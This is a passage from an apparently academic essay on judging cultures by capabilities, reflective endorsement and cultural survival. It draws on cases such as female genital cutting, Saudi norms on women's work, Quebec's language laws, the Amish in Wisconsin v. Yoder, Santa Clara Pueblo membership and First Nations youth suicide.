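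Even if the advantage is real, the custom may leave the group as a whole worse off, as with foot-binding. Mackie's theory predicts that cutting should be nearly universal or nearly absent among families who marry one another. Lawson and Gibson report that researchers found no such pattern in 45 Sudanese communities, where families varied widely. Howard and Gibson did not find it in their 47 groups either, but they did find that families were disproportionately likely to follow their group's common practice. Lawson and Gibson conclude that persuading even a few families to stop could help, without a mass pledge.

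Female genital cutting does badly when judged by capabilities. It can damage health, it permanently removes part of the body, and an adult usually makes the decision for a child. A mother might reply that an uncut daughter would lose her friends and her chance of marriage, which are also on Nussbaum's list. Under Sen's approach, people would have to weigh these losses against the injury. Nussbaum's thresholds do not allow one to offset the other, so a society that makes a mother choose between them fails her daughter either way, though this does not settle what the mother should do.

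### Protecting the option

Critics call capability standards paternalistic because such standards let experts overrule people's judgment of their own good. Nussbaum replies that governments should normally protect people's opportunities without requiring anyone to use them. For example, a woman who could have a satisfying sex life is still free to choose celibacy. If genital cutting has taken away her capacity for sexual pleasure, she can't choose either a satisfying sex life or celibacy in the same sense. Nussbaum makes an exception for children and accepts compulsory education, because a child who is free to skip school may grow up with fewer opportunities.

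This reply works well against cutting a child but is harder to apply when a young person chooses something outsiders consider harmful. Lawson and Gibson describe research in rural Tanzania, where many girls marry before 18. Most women there reported choosing their own husbands, and the evidence that early marriage reduced their well-being was mixed. People interviewed knew early marriage was risky but saw few alternatives, partly because of poverty and because girls could become pregnant outside marriage anyway. Banning early marriage without creating alternatives could therefore make some girls worse off. A capability standard allows us to respect a girl's choice and still criticise how few options she had.

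### Western bias and the choice of items

Anthropologists object more broadly to the label "harmful cultural practices", which United Nations bodies have applied mainly to customs in poor countries. According to Lawson and Gibson, the label wrongly implies that modern Western customs are harmless, and can make poverty look like a moral failing. Earp and Johnsdotter (2021), in *Current critiques of the WHO policy on female genital mutilation*, report that many researchers dispute both the terms and the factual claims in the dominant Western account of genital cutting. Type IV, for example, includes pricking a girl's genitals, while many Western countries allow parents to have a healthy boy's foreskin removed. A critic can fairly ask for the same standard in both cases, but this would mean judging Western customs too and gives no reason to stop worrying about type III.

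Nussbaum answers the charge of bias by arguing that her list could win an overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement among people who accept the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. The interviews in Guinea offer some support, since families had given up cutting but kept their ideas about honour. Consensus looks less likely on other items. Nussbaum includes choice about reproduction, but 58 percent of people in UNDP's index say abortion is never justified. The possibility of future consensus is a weak reply to people who currently reject an item.

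Sen can avoid defending a particular list by leaving the choice to public reasoning. The disagreement about how much each item matters may also be smaller than it looks. Suppose four people think that a unit of literacy is worth ½, ⅓, ¼ or ⅕ as much as a unit of health. All four must prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy. They would disagree if the second option had four units of literacy instead of two. So a capability standard may rank some cultures or customs clearly and leave others unranked, which reflects such disagreement more accurately than a single score would.

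Public reasoning works only if people can take part and speak freely. Young girls can't join a debate about whether to cut them. Adults may also hide their views. *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting* reports this from South Central Ethiopia, where researchers used indirect questions. A village meeting that condemned cutting might therefore be a poor guide to what families intend to do.

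The capabilities approach also has a bias towards individual choice that none of these replies removes. Some people value commitments, such as a monk's lifelong vow, because they close off options. A defender of capabilities can count the opportunity to take such a vow as valuable in itself. This is harder to do for a way of life that depends on other people. Nobody can choose to live in a close-knit farming village unless enough neighbours stay, so giving each villager a better chance to leave may take that choice away from those who want to stay.

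## Does it settle the matter if people approve of their own culture?

Villagers who give up opportunities to keep their village close-knit may think this is well worth it, and it seems natural to let them decide. The standard of reflective endorsement is based on this idea. It holds that a culture serves its people if they would approve of it when informed and free from pressure.

Judging a culture by whether its own people approve of it respects their authority over their lives, so nobody has to defer to an economist's index or a philosopher's list. It also uses what they know. A woman who keeps a strict Sabbath knows what the rest is worth to her and how much trouble the rules cause, while a visitor may notice only the things she can't do.

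### Judges who learned their values from the defendant

People learn many of their values from the culture they are judging. A woman who grew up hearing that good wives obey may think hard about obedience at 30 and still approve of it, because obedience is part of her idea of a good life. Her approval is sincere, but she might feel it whether or not obedience did her any good.

We can't dismiss people's approval of their culture just because they learned the values behind it. Its critics learned theirs from parents, teachers and books too. But approval is only strong evidence that a custom is good for people if they would be much less likely to approve of a bad one. Where nearly everyone learns to approve, a complaint is stronger evidence than praise. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of people approve of a custom if it serves them well, and 80 percent approve even if it serves them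 badly, because they grew up with it. One member's approval then multiplies the odds that the custom is good by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, while one member's disapproval multiplies the odds that it is bad by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

This circularity weakens approval as evidence that a culture is good for people. It is less of a problem for the idea that people have a right to run their own lives, because that right doesn't depend on choosing well.

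### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't reach them, but by that measure he loses nothing by going without them.

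Elster called the result an adaptive preference, a term unrelated to "adaptive" in biology. He thought people form such preferences unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something they can't have. Sen similarly distrusts satisfaction as a measure because people who have always been poor often learn to want only what they think they can get. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, this is a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being.

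Nussbaum found examples among poor women in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, she hated the violence but thought wives simply had to endure it. Nussbaum also described malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and showed no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they began protesting to local officials.

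Vasanti still valued safety. She disliked the violence but didn't expect anything better, so asking in a survey whether she accepted her marriage would not have shown what she thought of it. The women in Andhra Pradesh may not have known that anything better was possible. Neither case is quite like that of the fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Resignation and ignorance are easier to correct than a change in what people value, since a way out or some information may be enough.

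### When should approval count for less?

Elster judged a preference by how it formed. He contrasted the fox with people who deliberately adjust their aims to their circumstances, which he called character planning. A pianist who will never have a solo career might set out to enjoy accompanying singers, and that seems fine. But it is hard to say exactly how she differs from the fox. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that the difference can't simply be that the fox's change was unconscious, because hunger also arises unconsciously and nobody distrusts a hungry person's wish for food.

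Colburn proposes instead that a preference is defective if the person can't be aware of what explains it. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes are sour while admitting that he believes it only because he can't reach them, whereas the pianist can admit what explains the preference and still keep it. Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences that have hidden causes. A man may take up farming because there is no other work, come to love it without noticing why, and have an excellent life. If we discounted every taste people acquired by getting used to what was available, we would have to discount most of what anyone likes about their own culture.

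Bruckner would ask people themselves. He thinks an adaptive preference is sound if the person endorses it after reflecting on both what she prefers and how she came to prefer it. The philosopher John Christman similarly asks whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she thought about how it developed. These tests work well for someone like Vasanti. If she realised that she put up with violence partly because she had never seen a wife leave, she might well stop accepting it.

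Tests based on a person's own approval work less well when upbringing has shaped that person more deeply. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Paul Benson's example of a successful 18-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she believes her worth depends on them. Benson doubts that she would have resisted this belief even if she had watched herself acquiring it. Colburn discusses a case from Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife who grew up to value obedience doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such a disobedient feeling. A test based on endorsement would treat her wish to be obedient, rather than her reluctance, as her own, but Friedman thinks the reluctance may be more truly hers.

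Some philosophers avoid this result by holding that certain preferences, such as a preference for subservience, can never be autonomous. Others, including Friedman, reject this restriction. She argues that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage may be acting on what she cares about most, though Friedman considers her less autonomous than a woman who rejects subservience. Under a test that excluded such commitments, people's judgement would count only when it agreed with the philosopher's.

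Serene Khader's test concerns what a preference does to a person's life. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and that we believe the person might change if she examined it and had better conditions. Khader deliberately keeps her idea of flourishing vague and wants aid workers to fill in the details by talking with the people they hope to help.

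She also warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may assume that someone who makes the best of a bad situation would choose the same thing if she had better options. They may overlook a trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV infection because she could lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she refused him. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

The reviewer asks why Khader calls some of these preferences adaptive at all, since if a woman has made a sensible choice from bad options, the fault is in the options. Khader also admits that people who really don't want to flourish are difficult for her theory. Her test avoids circularity because it doesn't rely on the values a person grew up with. But it relies instead on a minimal list of goods, which determines which approvals to discount. Anyone who turned to endorsement to avoid such lists still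 has to accept one, though it is much shorter than Nussbaum's.

### Women who know what they are agreeing to

Observers can easily exaggerate how thoroughly people absorb the values around them. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, criticises two pictures that Western feminists often have of women elsewhere: the prisoner, who follows a custom only because others force her to, and the dupe, who believes in every part of it. Narayan's main counterexample is the women of the Pirzada, a Sufi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public.

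These women complain that the burqa makes them hot and faint, that they can't see properly and trip into drains, and that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their schooling and call themselves "frogs in a well". Yet many value the veil as part of who they are and as a sign of their standing among other Muslims. It also has practical uses. A woman can put it on over old clothes when she is in a hurry, or tell her husband that she is going to the bazaar and walk past him on her way to the cinema.

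Narayan describes such women as bargaining with patriarchy. They choose a bundle that includes things they don't want because they lack the power to take only the parts they do. This is a strong objection to treating compliance as a sign of a damaged mind, but it also makes approval harder to interpret. A Pirzada woman who says she would keep the veil may approve of the reputation, family affection and place in the community that come with it, and only tolerate the veil itself. Her choice is evidence that the bundle is better for her than her alternatives, but not that it has to contain everything it does.

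Narayan proposes a deliberately minimal test of autonomy. A normal adult's choice counts if she has no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody literally coerces her, even if she is under heavy social pressure and has only one acceptable option. The test is meant to limit what governments may forbid adults to do. Narayan thinks police who tear off women's veils are no less patriarchal than police who force women to wear them, and she prefers policies that give women education, jobs and legal rights. But a choice can deserve protection from the police and still be poor evidence that the custom serves the woman who follows it.

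### Ideal advisers

We could ask what people would approve of if they knew everything relevant, rather than what they approve of now. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt imagined exposing a person's desires, repeatedly and vividly, to all the relevant facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy and counted a desire as rational if it would survive it.

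In the 1980s Peter Railton, another American philosopher, changed the question slightly by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, less informed person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton's version avoids a problem with simply asking what a person would want for himself if he knew everything. Such a person would have no use for a guidebook, but he would still want his less informed self to buy one.

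Information can correct approval that depends on a factual mistake. Some of the Fijian women who avoided freshwater eels might eat them if they learned that the eels are not toxic. But no fact about dehydration or eels will refute the belief that obedience is a virtue. An adviser who has the obedient wife's values and all the facts may tell her to keep obeying. If we remove everything the adviser learned from her culture, she will have hardly any values left to base her advice on.

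The adviser must also fully grasp, in imagination as well as intellectually, what each possible life would be like, according to Norlin's 1995 review of Connie Rosati's article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Rosati objects that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had absorbed so many lives might have become so different from the person being advised that the person would have no reason to accept the advice.

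David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994, which is that some lives depend on not knowing about others. The adviser would have to forget the cities she has seen to understand from the inside what it is like to be a villager who has never imagined living anywhere else, but she would have to remember those cities to compare the two lives. Even if she could live each life in turn, with her memory wiped in between, and recall them all at the end, her personality at that point might make the village look dull or the city look lonely.

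The difficulty also arises in ordinary decisions. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. A woman deciding whether to enter a convent can't fully know what life there would be like for her, and after ten years she may value silence far more than she does now. She may be glad if she enters, and equally glad if she instead falls in love and has a family. If people come to approve of whichever life they lead, their approval can't determine which life is better.

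Paul's argument doesn't make all advice useless. If most women who entered a convent bitterly regretted it, a woman considering it would have good reason to hesitate, even if she could imagine little of the life. Regret, like complaint, is informative because it goes against what we would expect people to learn from the experience.

### A norm that most men privately rejected

People may also follow a norm that they don't approve of and wrongly believe that everyone else approves of it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation.

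In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In October 2017 they brought 500 of these men, aged 18 to 35, to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30 from the same area. All had at least some college education, and on average each knew 15 of the others in his group. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87 percent agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home".

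The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low. The researchers showed a random half of all the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

| | Not shown the true figure | Shown the true figure |
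|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife interviewed for a job outside the home | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The last three rows come from phone calls to 381 of the men three to five months later. The rise in employment could easily be due to chance, but the rises in applications and interviews are unlikely to be. The men who had seen the true figure still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support, 57 percent compared with 44 percent. These results depend on husbands' reports about their wives, and the researchers could not include about a quarter of the original sample.

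The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national online survey of about 1,500 young married men. Of those asked directly, 82 percent supported women working outside the home. Other men received a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal his view on any one of them. Only some lists included the statement about women working, and the difference in average counts implied that 80 percent agreed with it, almost the same as when men answered openly. In the same survey, 92 percent underestimated other men's support, and only 4 percent had a wife who worked outside the home.

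So a norm can last even when most of the people who uphold it reject it in private. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men were the most mistaken about what others thought. The Saudi men began to change their behaviour after learning a single number, whereas the families in Mackie's account of foot-binding were caught in a marriage convention and would have needed a pledge to stop together even if they all knew that the others wanted to stop.

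The 87 percent figure needs careful reading, because a man can think that women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to. Of the men who saw the true figure, two-thirds still took the gift card, though some of their wives may not have wanted a job. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a study of male and female students in Riyadh, found a similar underestimation of support for women's work, but markedly different patterns in students' answers about how a mother's job affects her family.

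The hotel experiment also recorded the views of husbands rather than wives. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore worked with a Saudi survey company that was hiring about 300 women for a day. The women had expressed interest in making calls from home, and the company offered them 20 percent more pay to interview people in malls instead. When the company told a random group that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home, the share choosing the malls rose from 18 to 33 percent. Some women had evidently been staying at home because they overestimated how many people disapproved.

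### Evidence from outside the circle

Asking people privately whether they approve of their culture is the simplest improvement on asking them in public. It removes some of the pressure to conform, and it can reveal hidden opposition, as some studies of pluralistic ignorance have found, or hidden support, as researchers found with genital cutting in Ethiopia. But privacy doesn't make people's views any more independent of what they learned growing up.

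Researchers can learn more by asking about each part of a custom and about alternatives that people don't currently have. A Pirzada woman could say whether she would keep the veil if her reputation didn't depend on it, and whether she would give up seclusion but keep the veil. Her answers would separate what she values from what she puts up with, though they would still be guesses about a life she hasn't lived.

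What people do when their options improve is better evidence than what they say in a survey, because they have to live with the result. The Saudi women who chose to work in the malls gave up the convenience of working from home. Those who turned down the extra pay even after hearing about men's support gave some evidence that they preferred working from home, though they may have had strict husbands or young children. Choices like these are less affected by social pressure than survey answers are, and they may also reveal values that people have never put into words.

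People who have lived in two cultures know the alternative firsthand. If people who moved from village to city and people who moved from city to village both prefer the city, upbringing can't easily explain their agreement, because they grew up in different places. But people who move are unusual, and the comparison leaves out those who could not afford to leave. Paul's problem also remains, because living in the city may have changed what the former villagers want.

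Education can introduce people to alternatives without requiring them to move. The philosopher Diana Meyers describes programmes on genital cutting that ask women to explore their feelings about sex, to imagine the grief of families whose daughters have died, or to picture the lives of women who share their religion but not their culture. The last exercise is especially useful because a woman can keep her faith while discovering that it doesn't require the practice. But women who change their minds may have learned to please new teachers. A fairer test would also let them hear from women who value the practice, and ask them again some years after the teachers had left.

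## Does the survival of a culture matter apart from the good of its members?

If enough people change their minds about a custom, it disappears. When a whole language or way of life disappears this way, many people feel a loss, even if everyone who gave it up is better off. Survival standards, which judge a culture by whether it lasts, are based on that feeling, but people who use them may have different things in mind when they say a culture lasts.

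### What can survive

A population survives if its members keep having descendants. A group survives as an organised body if it keeps its rules and some way of deciding who belongs. A culture survives if somebody still practises its way of life, whoever their ancestors were.

The history of the Hutterites, a Christian group that holds property in common, shows that a way of life, the group that practises it and the families who belong to it do not always survive together. According to the University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren*, more than 15,000 Hutterites lived in Moravia by 1600. But all the Hutterites who later lived in Russia descended from fewer than 24 families who joined between 1755 and 1790, so the way of life had outlived the population that began it. The church in Russia then continued for about forty years without common property, its most distinctive practice. When the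 Hutterites moved to North America in the 1870s, most of them took up separate family farms, and many of their descendants joined Mennonite churches, so these families continued without the group or its way of life.

In the first half of the twentieth century, many anthropologists explained a custom by what it contributed to a society. A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, a leading functionalist, held that the function of a funeral or a marriage rule was its part in maintaining the social structure. This way of explaining customs makes it easy to conclude that a practice is good if it keeps a society going.

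However, a practice can help a society last at its members' expense. Serfdom helped to hold medieval estates together by stopping serfs from leaving. A society may also last in spite of its customs. Suppose 100 societies adopt a custom and 40 of them last 500 years, while 60 out of 100 similar societies without it last as long. Societies with the custom are less likely to last, but a visitor who sees only the 40 survivors will find that the custom has lasted for centuries in every one.

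Competition between groups might eliminate harmful customs, but only slowly. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of conflict between small groups in New Guinea to estimate that a custom that helps groups survive would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. The defeated groups died out as groups, but many of their members survived and joined neighbouring groups.

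### Quebec's language laws

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gives the best-known defence of cultural survival as a goal for governments. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), he discusses three Quebec laws meant to preserve French. One barred French speakers and immigrants, but not English-speaking Canadians, from sending their children to English-language schools. Another required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and a third banned commercial signs in any language other than French. Quebec now allows other languages on signs if French is the most prominent, and in 2025 it extended the workplace rules to businesses with as few as 25 employees.

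Taylor thinks the main purpose of such laws is to make sure that there will be people who want to speak French. Defending the laws by treating French as a resource, like clean air, that people may want to use leaves this purpose out. Quebec's policies "actively seek to create members of the community", so the government is not neutral between residents who want to keep their ancestors' culture and those who would rather drop it.

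Taylor argues that a society can have a goal like this and still be liberal if it respects people who don't share the goal and protects everyone's fundamental rights, including life, liberty, free speech and freedom of religion. He thinks governments may restrict lesser freedoms, such as putting up a shop sign in the language of one's choice, if they have a strong reason. The boundary is harder to draw than this suggests. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down Quebec's ban on signs in other languages, although it accepted that the province could require French alongside them. Quebec then brought the ban back using a constitutional clause that lets legislatures override some court rulings for a limited time.

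The approval of future French speakers can't justify the school law, because the law helps to produce that approval. A girl who went to an English school instead might be just as glad she did.

A defence based on the good of people alive today is more promising. Imagine 100 families who all value living among other French speakers. Each would gain 3 units by sending its children to an English school, but each family that leaves makes French less useful, and each of the 100 families loses 0.05 units as a result. A family that leaves alone gains 2.95. If all of them leave, each gains 3 and loses 5, so all are worse off. The families could reasonably vote for a law that forbids the choice each would make alone, much as parents who bound their daughters' feet could gain from a joint pledge to stop. This argument does not assume that French has value of its own. But it works only if the families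 care about French, and it gives no reason to preserve the language if their descendants stop caring.

The philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Kwame Anthony Appiah both rejected such a guarantee. The preface to *Multiculturalism*, a collection of replies to Taylor, summarises Habermas's view that people have individual rights to associate freely and to be free from discrimination, but that these rights cannot guarantee any culture's survival. He thought that preserving cultures like endangered species would take away their vitality and people's freedom to revise or reject what they inherited. Appiah agreed with Taylor that governments may pursue some collective goals, but did not think a culture's indefinite survival was one of them.

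Taylor (2017) later wrote that Quebec could not keep basing a shared identity on its past, and would have to redefine that identity repeatedly as its people changed. This makes survival a more attractive goal but a vaguer one. If Quebeckers can replace any part of their culture and still count as continuing it, it is hard to say what would count as failure, except perhaps the loss of French.

### Culture as a context for choice

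Will Kymlicka, another Canadian philosopher, gives culture a more modest role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), he values it for what it does for individuals. People need a range of meaningful options to run their own lives, and they learn from their culture what the options are and why someone might care about them. It also gives them a secure sense of belonging, and their self-respect depends partly on how others treat their group.

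Kymlicka then argues from equality. A government can avoid having an official religion, but it has to run its schools and offices in some language. This gives people who grow up speaking the majority's language an unearned advantage, so minorities can fairly ask for help. He thinks the strongest claims, including claims to self-government, belong to Indigenous peoples and national minorities whom a larger state absorbed by force. He thinks immigrants have weaker claims because they chose to leave the society where their culture was dominant.

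Kymlicka's most useful distinction is between external protections and internal restrictions. An external protection limits what outsiders can do to a group, such as buying up its land. An internal restriction limits what members can do, for instance by punishing them for giving up the group's religion. He defends the first and rejects the second. Quebec's school law is hard to classify because it limits the growth of English among newcomers but also stops French-speaking parents from choosing English schools.

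The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that people need cultural materials, but not all from one culture. Americans have drawn on the Bible, Roman myths and the Grimms' fairy tales without belonging to a single culture that contains all three. He also worries that protecting a culture means choosing one supposedly pure version of it and making it harder for people to adapt. Kymlicka replies that borrowed stories become meaningful options only once people share them through a common language and practices. He wants minorities to be able to continue their culture for as long as they wish, but does not want to freeze it.

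Kymlicka's argument works well for people already living in a culture. A fifty-year-old who speaks only Welsh would lose a great deal if everyone around her switched to English. But the argument does not show that Welsh has to last. If the change took four generations and each generation grew up fluent in the language around it, everyone might have a rich context for choice throughout. The argument therefore supports protecting people from the sudden or forced loss of their culture much better than it supports making the culture last forever.

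The British political philosopher Brian Barry thinks Kymlicka misunderstands equality. In Barry's view, a disability takes away opportunities, while a religion or culture affects only whether someone wants to use them. One case in this debate is that of Simcha Goldman, a rabbi and US Air Force officer who wanted to wear a yarmulke in uniform. On Barry's account, a dress code leaves a religious officer with the same opportunity to serve as everyone else, and he has to accept the consequences of his beliefs. Kymlicka's defenders answer that an opportunity is worth little to someone who can use it only by taking on an excessive burden. They also point out that the usual rules already suit the majority. The working calendar, for example, follows the majority's holidays. This answer is convincing where an exemption places little burden on other people, as one for a yarmulke probably does, but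 it is weaker where the burden falls on children or other members of the minority.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist, was especially concerned about that cost. Rights that protect a minority from outsiders can strengthen the men who run it, and leaders who claim to speak for the whole group may exaggerate how much women agree with them. Kymlicka can reply that he rejects internal restrictions. But the leaders of a self-governing group may use their power to restrict women, so a government can't always grant self-government without allowing such restrictions. One possible solution is to make self-government conditional on a bill of rights. Other feminists prefer to give the women affected more say, partly because intervention can backfire. The political theorist Cécile Laborde found that France's ban on headscarves in state schools encouraged some Muslim parents to move their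 daughters to religious schools, where they would meet fewer people with other views.

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist who defends a very limited state, rejects any special protection for cultures. He thinks people have an individual right to form associations and to leave them, and that the state should be indifferent to whether those associations survive. He accepts that some communities would then keep their children illiterate, arrange their marriages or deny them ordinary medical care. The right to leave may be enough for an adult who joined freely, but a child did not choose to join and may reach adulthood without the money or schooling needed to leave.

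### Amish children and high school

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one from a related church, who stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade. The children were 14 and 15, and Wisconsin required attendance until 16. A county court fined each father $5. The Amish live by farming and similar work, keep apart from the modern world, and believe that high school would draw their children away at the age when they should be learning Amish work and preparing for baptism.

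The Supreme Court ruled for the parents. An expert on the Amish testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy their communities. Another expert called Amish practical training for teenagers ideal preparation for Amish life. The justices stressed that the Amish accepted eight years of school, supported themselves and obeyed the law. They called the community's success over more than 200 years in America "strong evidence" that its members could meet their duties as citizens without another year or two of school.

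This is reasonable evidence that the Amish can run a stable community, but poor evidence that an Amish education serves each child, because a community can last even if many of its children would have done better elsewhere. The testimony that the training was ideal for Amish life also depended on the children staying. The majority found no specific evidence of how many left. Justice Byron White voted with the majority but thought the question was close, and noted testimony that the Amish had lost members while their total number grew. Justice William O. Douglas cited a researcher who found that 30 percent had left one church in Pennsylvania, and others who reported rates of up to 50 percent.

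Douglas also objected that only one of the three children had testified. Frieda Yoder said that she left school because of her own religion, so Douglas accepted the ruling for her father. He wanted courts to hear from the other two children before excusing their fathers, since a child who hoped to become a pianist or an oceanographer would have to break with the Amish. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, that nobody had shown a conflict between them and their children, and that the Court did not have to decide how to handle one.

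*Yoder* supports protecting cultural survival less than it may seem to. The Court protected the parents' religious freedom, and the threat to the community mattered because it showed how heavily the school law burdened that freedom. The justices said that a way of life based on secular values, however admirable, would not have justified an exemption. Taylor's argument for French would therefore have failed this test. Kukathas could accept the ruling and go much further, since he would also let parents keep their children out of the first eight years of school. The case is harder for Kymlicka, because an exemption that protects the Amish from the state also limits what their children can choose later.

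### Who belongs to the Santa Clara Pueblo?

Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico, married a Navajo man in 1941. Two years earlier the Pueblo had adopted a rule that admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation and still lived there as adults, but they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. They also had no right to stay after their mother died or to inherit her home. After failing to persuade the tribe to change the rule, she and her daughter Audrey sued.

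The trial judge upheld the rule because he thought deciding who belonged was basic to the tribe's survival. He wrote that overruling the tribe would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The Court of Appeals disagreed, noting that the rule was recent and did not accurately identify who was culturally Santa Claran. The Martinez children had learned the culture and had a mother from the tribe, but the rule denied them membership. It protected the tribe's survival as an organised body but made it somewhat harder for the culture to survive, because it excluded people who could have carried on the culture as members.

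In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the tribe without deciding whether its membership rule was fair. A 1968 law required tribes to give people equal protection, but people could enforce it in federal court only by challenging a detention. The justices refused to add another way. They thought that federal lawsuits would undermine tribal self-government, which Congress also wanted to protect, and that tribal courts and councils could apply the law.

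Okin's objection applies fully here, because the women who lost most from the rule had to seek help from the institutions that enforced it. But the tribe's claim to govern itself does not depend on its culture being good for every member, or on cultural survival having value in itself. Tribes governed themselves before the United States existed, and many writers on Indigenous rights base their claims on that history and on the land and power that settlers took. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev therefore argues that outsiders should be especially reluctant to override a group that their own state has oppressed, even when the group discriminates against women, unless there is serious physical harm. This can be a good reason to leave the decision to the Pueblo even if the Pueblo decided wrongly.

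### What is a right to leave worth?

Leaving is hardest in a community whose members own no property of their own. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), former members of the Interlake Colony, a Hutterite farm in Manitoba, asked for a share of its assets. The colony had expelled them after they joined another church. They had worked there for years, but they had signed articles stating that all property belonged to the colony and that anyone who left or was expelled would receive nothing. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them. The majority held that the colony, though prosperous, was not a commercial enterprise, because its farming was part of its religious life. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to give up a religion and that the colony's rules made this almost impossible. Alexi's *The colony is entitled to a call for expulsion*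 quotes a later judge who drew on the case to conclude that people who validly lose their membership also lose the right to live on the colony.

Suppose that *I* is how well a member's life goes inside the community, *O* is how well it would go outside once she had settled, and *C* is what it costs her to get there. She will stay if

*I* > *O* − *C*.

If life inside is worth 5 to a member, life outside is worth 8 and leaving means a loss of 4, she stays, although she would be better off if she could leave without that loss. A community can be worse than the alternative by up to *C*, the loss from leaving, and still keep her. Low departure rates are therefore good evidence that a community serves its members only if leaving involves little loss. It also matters whether members know *O*, the value of life outside, which Amish teenagers may find hard to judge if they have spent little time there.

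Kukathas could say that a person who would lose a great deal by leaving is still free to leave. That may be enough to decide whether the police should break up a colony, but it does not show that the colony is good for its members. The argument is least convincing for someone who has lived there since birth and signed the articles as a young adult with no other home.

Governments can't remove every hardship of leaving a religious community. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Barry distinguishes hardships that people have no right to impose from those that follow from other people's freedom. A state can't make a mother stay close to a son who has abandoned her faith, or make a church give him communion, but it can help with money and schooling. Paying every former member a full share of the assets might force a colony to sell its land, which would end the way of life for those who wanted to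 stay. A modest payment based on years of work would help people start again without forcing a sale. More schooling before the age of 16 would likewise help Amish children who later leave, though the Amish would object that the schooling itself would persuade some of them to go.

Canadian courts have paid more attention to how groups expel people than to what those people leave with. In 1992, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce the expulsion of members of another Hutterite colony, Lakeside, because the colony had not given them proper notice. It had ordered them to leave its land before the church body that was to hear their case had met. But Religlaw's *Canadian Supreme Court Refuses to Invalidate Archbishop's Expulsion of Church Members* reports a 2021 ruling that people have no general right to a fair procedure when a voluntary association expels them. A fair hearing also doesn't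 make leaving any easier for someone who wants to go.

### Cultural continuity and youth suicide

If losing a culture harms its members, then its survival matters for their sake. The best-known evidence of such harm comes from the First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde, 1998) compared youth suicide rates in nearly 200 communities in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. The overall rate was far higher than among other young people in the province, but more than half of the communities had no youth suicides.

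The psychologists looked for six signs that a community was preserving its culture and controlling its own future:

- a long-running claim to its traditional lands,
- a measure of self-government,
- control over schooling,
- control over health services,
- control over police and fire services,
- a building set aside for cultural activities.

Communities with none of these signs had 137.5 youth suicides a year per 100,000 young people. The rate generally fell as the number of signs rose, and communities with all six had no youth suicides. Self-government had the strongest association with a lower rate, which was 18 in communities that had it and 121 in those that did not.

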